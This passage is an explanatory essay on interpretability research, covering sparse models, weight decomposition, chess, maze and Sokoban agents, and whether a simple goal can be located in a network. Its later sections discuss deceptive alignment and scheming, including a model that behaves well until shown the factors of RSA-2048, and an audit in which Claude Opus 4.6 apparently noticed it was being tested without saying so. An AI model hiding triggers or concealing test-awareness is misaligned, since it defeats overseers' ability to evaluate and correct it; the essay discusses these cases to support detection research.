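Another task was to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, with two. Here too the model uses no stack. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. A very long list dilutes the average, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected error is much stronger evidence of explanatory faithfulness than only reproducing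 correct answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even so, the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the summary above have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

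At a fixed size, sparser models predict text less well. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models.

The sparse and dense models also match only in their average loss, the weakest of the three grades of sameness, so a sparse model is not a readable version of any particular dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate hidden activity between it and an existing dense model. When they switched the sparse model's quotation signal from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test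 with colons had a weaker effect. These results show that some features correspond, but the dense model could still process them quite differently.

Even in a small circuit, each weight may not make sense on its own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters. A rule passes if it holds at no more than half of the positions in the text, restoring the weight only at those positions repairs at least 75% of the damage from zeroing it, and restoring it only elsewhere repairs at most 25%. The strict version of the test averages over ten stretches of text that the rule-writing model never saw.

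| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the cleanest comparison. Between them, sparsity raises the share of weights that pass the test about sixfold. The fall from 12% to 0.4% in the last row shows how informal inspection can mislead, because nearly all the rules that seemed to fit that model were accidents of the text they came from. Even in the best of these models, 85% of the surviving weights fail, although passing requires describing only when a weight matters, not what it does.

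### Rewriting the weights into a standard form

Someone who has only the finished weights can still make them more readable without changing the function they compute. Merging the duplicate units in the six-unit |x| network was one such step. For some small networks, a program can do the whole conversion.

Take a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time and carries a hidden state forward. This one has two hidden values, u and v, which start at 0. For each new input x it computes

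u′ = (u − v)/2 + x

v′ = (u − v)/2 − x

and outputs u′. On the inputs 3, 5, 2 it outputs 3, 8, 7. The rule is hard to spot in the equations, but the hidden state only passes through linear maps, so we can replace it by any invertible mixture of itself and adjust the weights to compensate. With c = (u − v)/2 and p = (u + v)/2, the same network becomes

p′ = c

c′ = x

with output p′ + c′. It remembers the last two numbers and adds them. The matrix that updates (p, c) is in Jordan normal form, a standard form that linear algebra supplies for any square matrix, so nobody has to guess the right mixture.

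Michaud and colleagues automated this approach in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their system applied several such rewrites to trained recurrent networks, looked for a grid of whole numbers or bits underlying the hidden states, searched for a formula that reproduced the updates, and printed that formula as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4, then a leading language model, could not write a working program.

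This method undoes only the kinds of scrambling its designers listed, and it doesn't work on networks whose hidden states don't lie on a grid. A version that worked perfectly on all networks could also be used to decide which networks are equivalent, so no efficient one exists unless P equals NP.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Language models have no such compact hidden state, so parameter decomposition keeps the weights where they are and looks for the shortest faithful description of what they do. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

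W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activity, v, and writes to one direction in the outgoing activity, u. A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so choosing a split requires a criterion. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. Shrinking or deleting the others, in any combination, should leave the output for that input unchanged. To enforce this, they repeatedly search for the combination of deletions that changes the output most, and train the pieces to reduce that change. A penalty favours pieces that matter on few inputs, and a correction term makes the total equal the original matrix exactly.

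The phrase "in any combination" matters when parts of a network cancel. In the six-unit |x| network, deleting both members of the cancelling pair doesn't change the output, but deleting only one shifts the output at x = 1 by 3. If each member is a separate piece, both therefore count as necessary. But a single output piece can cover both members and respond to the difference between their activities, which is always zero, so that piece is never necessary. The method favours this second description because it needs fewer pieces, so it can reveal a cancellation that someone looking at single units would miss.

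Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were used, and an average of 205 matter at each position in a text. When they reran it with between half and four times as many pieces allowed, the number used hardly changed. This is encouraging, because transcoders, a rival method that imitates layers with simpler functions, produce more and more narrow components as more are allowed.

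Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". One pair makes the model attend to recent words, and both pieces spread over several attention heads. Removing their interaction destroys the attention to recent words in every head that had it, so studying the heads one by one would have revealed only fragments of one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

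The description is far from exact, though. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12% of its training. The outputs hold up moderately well under a short search for harmful deletions, but after 160 steps they no longer resemble the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. The method also assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. If a mechanism needed all its parts every time, the shortest description would be the whole network.

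### Is the plain version as easy to find?

None of these methods would make much progress on an obfuscated network. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that this might not matter. He says finding the plain version of an obfuscated circuit is as easy as finding the obfuscated one, so if gradient descent can find the obfuscated version, it can also find the plain one.

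The limits from cryptography apply to a reader who receives only the finished code. Whoever made the code usually wrote a plain program first and then scrambled it, so they had both versions. By the same reasoning, a training process strong enough to produce a scrambled network should also be strong enough to produce a key to it. Christiano therefore asks for a method that can read any weights when given a hint that is no harder to learn than the network itself.

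This assumes three things. A suitable hint must exist for every mechanism that gradient descent can find. The hint must be easy for gradient descent to produce, even though, unlike a programmer, it keeps no plain draft. Training must also reward the hint, which requires a way to score it.

The network that outputs 0 by checking 60,000 random requirements casts doubt on the first assumption. That network and the all-zero one are both easy to produce, but nobody knows of a short hint that would let a reader confirm that they give the same output on every input.

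ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* works through a different hard case, the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random whole number a below n, and n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. One is 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17. It passes because 1,104 happens to be a multiple of 4, 12 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 1,105.

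A number can therefore pass the Fermat test either because it is prime or through a run of coincidences. If gradient descent has learned this test, the hint would have to let a reader tell which of the two mechanisms made a given number pass.

The Rabin-Miller test provides such a hint. It repeatedly halves the exponent n − 1 and checks the remainder when a raised to that exponent is divided by n. With a = 2 and n = 1,105, the exponents 1,104 and 552 both give 1, but 276 gives 781. So 781 squared leaves a remainder of 1. If n were prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 could do that, so 1,105 is not prime.

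The example casts doubt on whether the hint is as easy to learn as the test. The Rabin-Miller test is somewhat more complicated than Fermat's, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive it automatically from the simpler one. Mathematicians knew Fermat's version long before anyone found the stronger tests in the 1970s. The best hope is a hint that only marks which parts of the Fermat test to randomise, since that could take fewer numbers to specify than the test itself. Another strong test, a randomised version of the AKS test, looks promising because it does much the same calculation with a + X in place of a, where X is an unknown. Even if the hint takes fewer numbers to specify, one of the two learning problems might be much easier for gradient descent than the other.

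So the primality example isn't a counterexample, and ARC has no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart. ARC still sees only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to use for detecting when an AI system predicts a good outcome only because someone will have tampered with the sensors.

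The Fermat test is also easy to read. A person can learn its steps in a minute and still not know whether a given number passed because it is prime. Although Christiano's argument is about scrambled code, the example shows a difficulty that would remain even if every network came with a readable version.

### What happens with large models

Some researchers now doubt that large models need untangling. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own units are its natural building blocks. The last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability research relied on, had almost no interpretable units. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons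 as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that the models' units are predictable and can be described concisely.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each unit in a language model and what the unit adds to the output. One unit in an eight-billion-weight Llama model adds "John" in response to a question about password cracking (John the Ripper is a password cracker) and to one about the Gospels. The pairing seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates the unit. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

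This is compatible with the finding that hardly any single weight in the dense models had a reliable description, because a unit can have a clear role while most of the weights attached to it do not. Turner, Wu and Batson study one likely reason in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). When many features share a few dimensions, the weights calculated between them include large ones between features that never occur together. Such a weight looks like part of the mechanism but is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. If researchers could identify these weights reliably, they might be able to remove them and leave a sparse, readable model. Turner and colleagues are working on this in a one-layer transformer.

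Meanwhile, two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from full recovery. The December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team spent years trying to decompose models into parts and explain how the parts interact, but it now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less, and monitors that inspect hidden activity directly are needed more urgently. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour.

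*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to inspect a language model's hidden activity by translating it into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes a pattern of hidden activity in words, and a second copy rebuilds the pattern from that description. The two copies are trained together to make the rebuilt pattern match the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but didn't say so.

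This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. The descriptions also concern activity on particular inputs and don't recover the mechanism in the weights.

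## Can a simple goal run on a tangled mechanism?

Someone worried about what an AI system might do may not need its whole mechanism. Knowing its goal could be enough, and many goals are easy to state. It would be convenient if a simple goal were also easy to find, even in a network that is otherwise a mess. But "a simple goal" can mean at least three things:

1. The behaviour has a short description, such as "it wins at chess".
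2. A small component inside the network holds the goal, and changing that component would redirect the rest.
3. The network already has a concept, such as checkmate, and a short pointer marks that concept as the thing to pursue.

A thermostat has a small component of this kind, its dial. Water running downhill has no such component, although its behavior can also be described briefly, as flowing to the lowest point it can reach.

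### A world model, an optimiser and a goal

Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a trained model into a world model, a procedure that searches for good actions, and a "mesa-objective", the goal that the procedure works towards. The prefix comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a learned model is itself an optimiser. On this picture, the model's complexity is roughly

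complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimiser + complexity of the goal

Hubinger uses the sum to compare two possible results of training. An aligned model has the goal that its designers intended. A deceptively aligned one has some other long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and behaves well in training only to protect its chance of achieving that goal later. Both need much the same world model and optimiser, so they differ mainly in the last term. The aligned model has to specify everything the designers want, which may take a lot of space. The deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal and work out what the designers want while it runs, which takes extra computation but no extra weights. Hubinger concludes that a preference for simplicity favours deception once the intended goal is complex enough. He doesn't claim that real models will divide up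 so neatly.

Robert Kirk objected in a comment that the deceptive model also needs a full account of what the designers want, because it has to act on that account. The account would be part of its world model. An aligned model has the same world model, so its goal could refer to the account already there. If so, the two goals might be about equally complex.

### Fifty bits for a goal

In his 2023 study of scheming, his term for this kind of deception, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how short such a reference could be. He first separates two measures that discussions of simplicity often confuse (Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*). "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program needed to reproduce the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is, roughly, how few weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. The first depends on the choice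 of language, like any description length. The second is hard to measure, but it counts weights, which a network has in limited supply.

Carlsmith notes that re-writing simplicity assumes the network implements some more abstract algorithm, so that the program doesn't just copy the network weight by weight. He leaves open how well arguments from simplicity would work without this assumption, which is in doubt for a tangled network.

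Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), any of which could serve as a goal. There are 2^50 strings of 50 zeros and ones, so each concept can have its own 50-bit address, and an efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits for an average concept. At one weight per bit, pointing to that concept takes about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. Doubling the number of concepts would add one bit to each address.

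The concept itself takes far more weights than the pointer to it. If 1% of a trillion weights represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept uses a million weights, which Carlsmith considers a conservative upper estimate. But a capable model needs those concepts anyway to understand the world, so adopting one as a goal adds only the pointer.

A complicated concept needn't have a longer pointer than a simple one. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection, is entry 125,355. Written in binary, the addresses are 4 and 17 bits long. Nothing guarantees that simpler concepts come first, and even if they do, the shorter address saves only 13 bits. Carlsmith concludes that schemers may well have simpler goals than other models, but that the advantage is probably tiny. He also doubts that anyone should rely heavily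 on the analogy with pointers and databases.

These figures are less encouraging for someone who has to read the weights. There are more than 10^535 ways to choose 50 weights out of a trillion, so even a small pointer can be hard to find. A 50-bit address also means nothing until the reader has found and understood the concept it refers to, which may be spread over a million other weights. A short pointer alone therefore doesn't support premise 2, the claim that simple functions have readable implementations.

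### Networks without a dial

The pointer also requires a separate place for the goal. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, another part of the same study, calls a system "clean" if its goal can be separated from the machinery that pursues it. In a "messy" system, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from many heuristics and impulses, each triggered by particular circumstances, and nobody can draw a sharp line between the system's goals and its abilities. Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree, puts humans somewhere in the middle, and thinks it is very much an open question how clean neural networks will be.

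In one of his examples, two equally intelligent and fit people work on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal-rights advocate who took the job to earn money for animal charities. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects both what he wants and how he handles the animals. Replacing his goal would therefore not turn him into the first worker.

Carlsmith expects pressure toward explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal when a system must cope with many unfamiliar situations, and toward local rules of thumb when it must act quickly in a narrow range of situations. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts would fail in another market.

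### Why a short goal can need many weights

Chess makes the cost of speed concrete. The rules, including what counts as winning, fit on a few pages, and so does a recipe for perfect play. Let V(s) be the result with best play for the player to move in position s: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules give V(s). Otherwise,

V(s) = the largest value of −V(s′), over every position s′ that one legal move can reach

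The rule has a minus sign because the opponent moves next. A program that applied this rule until every line of play had ended would never make a mistake. But a position has about 30 legal moves on average, so looking six moves ahead for each side means examining 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17, lines. At a billion lines per second, that would take 17 years, and most of the games would still be unfinished.

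A network has to produce its output after a fixed amount of computation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version of Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, whose move-choosing network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. Every position, easy or hard, passes through these layers once. The network can't run an exhaustive search, so its weights have to hold shortcuts that predict what a search would find.

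Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much of a search can be stored this way. They had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in the positions from ten million human games. This gave 15.3 billion scores, which would take a single machine about 24 years to compute. They trained transformers to predict the scores, then had them play the move with the best predicted score, without any search. The table compares the transformers with engines in the same tournament.

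| Player | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

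Memorised positions can't explain these results, since nearly every new game soon leaves the training data and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in it. The weights must contain patterns that carry over to new positions. More weights help, but with diminishing returns: going from 9 to 136 million adds 234 rating points, and doubling that adds only 40. The largest transformer is still 412 points behind the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would take about 91% of the points in a match between them. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that closing the gap needs better architectures or training, not just more weights.

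This shows a weakness in premise 2. Perfect chess is a simple function if we measure simplicity by the shortest program, but that measure doesn't count running time, and nobody knows of a small, fast network that plays perfect chess. A trained network computes a different function, an approximation that makes mistakes. "It plays to win" briefly describes that function's purpose but doesn't determine which move the network makes, so a simple goal doesn't imply a simple function.

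Even a short, exact description of a network may not explain how it works. Suppose a network learns chess only from games against itself, on hardware that makes no random errors. The rules, the training program and the seed of the random number generator then determine every weight, and they are far shorter than a list of the 109 million weights. Anyone could rerun the program and get the same network, but they would still not know why it prefers one move to another.

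### What is inside a strong chess network

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applies the final read-out of Leela's move-choosing network to the hidden activity after each layer. This gives the move that the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the read-out gave the winning move at a middle layer, but the network finally chose a different one. In some of these "forgotten" puzzles, the winning move was an immediate checkmate.

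Earlier work had found that this network looks ahead, in that its hidden activity represents later moves in the winning line and those representations affect its choice. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked in them. A single attention connection from the square where the third move would land to the square where the first would land often carried much of the look-ahead. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 in the same attention head together.

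The late layers, which favour safe play, overrode the result, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

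The mistakes did not come from the training objective, which is to match the moves that a search settles on. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Leela's network also has a preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but loses the win in some rare positions. The goal is simple, but the mechanism is a mixture of calculation and habit. Someone who had found only the look-ahead in the network would have wrongly predicted that it would play the winning move.

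In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to interpret a more recent Leela network. They trained sparse imitations of its attention and feed-forward layers, then looked for what each feature of the imitations meant. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a feature responded to one thing. Features from the feed-forward imitations averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units.

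Some features have exact meanings. One is active on every square that holds an opponent's knight and on no others. Tactical features are less exact. When a feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen is active, such a threat exists 67% of the time, but the feature is active for only 10% of such threats. Lin and colleagues attribute low coverage to splitting, where several narrow features each represent part of what a person would consider one idea.

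They also traced a mistake in a position where White can give checkmate at once. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another check 35.8%. The traced pathways suggest that the network gave too much importance to defending a pawn. This is progress in reading a strong network, but it explains one position at a time, and the pathways for rival moves run in parallel across many features.

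### Eleven copies of the cheese

The goal itself is easier to look for in smaller agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights, trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

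Whether the mouse goes to the cheese is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a square where the two routes split, and predicted the outcome from three distances, such as how far that square is from the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line, even after controlling for the length of the path.

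About halfway through the network, the hidden activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Eleven of the channels track the position of the cheese. Setting a single value in one of them to 5.5 often, but not always, sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Editing all eleven channels worked only slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that Mini and colleagues had not found.

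Redundancy of this kind shouldn't be surprising, since even weight decay doesn't merge duplicates.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

More recent work on Sokoban got further. In this puzzle game the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained a recurrent network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a model of how the game works. The network processes each position in several rounds, called ticks, before it moves.

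Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in the agent's hidden activity. For each square, a linear decoder with only 160 weights could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form routes. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent revises those that turn out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent by writing a different plan into its hidden activity.

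Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the decoder is unnecessary for a network of this type. They couldn't interpret 21 of its 96 channels, but most have a plain meaning. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means a box there will be pushed right. They identified 59 channels that carry the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

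They also read part of the mechanism from the weights. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls produce negative activity that travels back along the route and deletes it. Where two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other. If this account is right, multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 should stabilise longer routes. With that change, the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The same structures appeared in four other networks that started from different random weights.

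The agent prefers short routes because they connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the path channels doesn't reflect length at all, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per step in training. If each end of a route grew by one square per tick, a route of 6 squares would join up after 3 ticks and one of 10 squares after 5. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this difference in timing to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

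They describe the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent and whose learned value differs harmlessly from its training reward. Whether it counts as one depends on how much searching and valuing the definition requires. Either way, the network has no separate component for its simple goal, "prefer short routes", but the goal can still be read because the process that produces it is readable.

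### Inferring a goal from behaviour

People can recognise a system's goal even when its mechanism is tangled. They can see that a chess engine plays to win without looking inside it, and a weaker player who knows this can predict that they will lose, even if they can't predict the engine's moves.

The maze network shows that this has limits. During training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to much the same behaviour, so no one could have told the two goals apart by watching only those mazes. The difference showed up only because the researchers thought to move the cheese.

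Practical tests cannot detect some differences. Hubinger was responding to a suggestion that people could catch deceptive models by testing them on new kinds of input. He pointed out that a model may be able to recognise inputs that nobody can produce. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A model could behave well until its input contains the number's two factors. The model can check them with one multiplication, but finding them is infeasible with known methods. The network that recognises one secret password poses the same problem.

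This is why several researchers want to combine behavioural tests with examination of a model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that there is no established method for attributing goals reliably. Its language model agent moved through a grid towards a goal square. Decoders recovered a rough map from the agent's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. They find technical and conceptual problems with inferring goals from either behaviour or internal states.

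### Would a simple goal leave a compact trace?

There is a good case that a system with a simple goal would represent it once and share it across the network, at least if the system is very capable. A system that handles many unfamiliar situations can't store a response for each. It has to compare possible actions with some target, and many parts of the network need the same target. If 10,000 heuristics each contained their own 50-bit pointer to the goal, the pointers would take up 500,000 bits, whereas a shared pointer would take 50, plus the connections to it. Carlsmith finds this kind of saving the most persuasive reason to expect simplicity at all, because weights freed in one place can improve the network's performance elsewhere.

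Larger models may also need fewer shortcuts. Hubinger argues that extra computation lets a model use a simpler algorithm that takes longer to run, which would move it some way back from stored habits towards explicit search. Scheming may require an unusually clean goal. Carlsmith points out that a model that is helpful out of habit can rely on local rules, but a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on calculating what serves its real aim. Schemers, the systems people most want to detect, would then be the most likely to contain a goal that can be found.

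The experiments offer some support. Changing one number in the maze network could redirect the mouse, and 160 weights were enough to decode the Sokoban plans. In Leela, Lin and colleagues found a late feature that is active mostly in positions the network rates as clearly winning.

But these traces show where the target is, or how well things are going, on a particular input. The cheese channels give the position of the cheese, not the rule for choosing between the cheese and the corner. The researchers also knew in advance that cheese, boxes and checkmates mattered. If they hadn't known the goal, they would have had to search all the concepts in the network for one that plays a special role.

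The economy argument is also weaker for goals that never change. An assistant that gets a new instruction every few minutes has to represent the current one in a form the rest of the network can use. A chess network has only played to win, so training never rewarded it for keeping that goal separate, and its preference for winning could be built into thousands of judgements about pawns and kings. A goal that stayed the same throughout training might therefore be harder to find in the network than a recent instruction.
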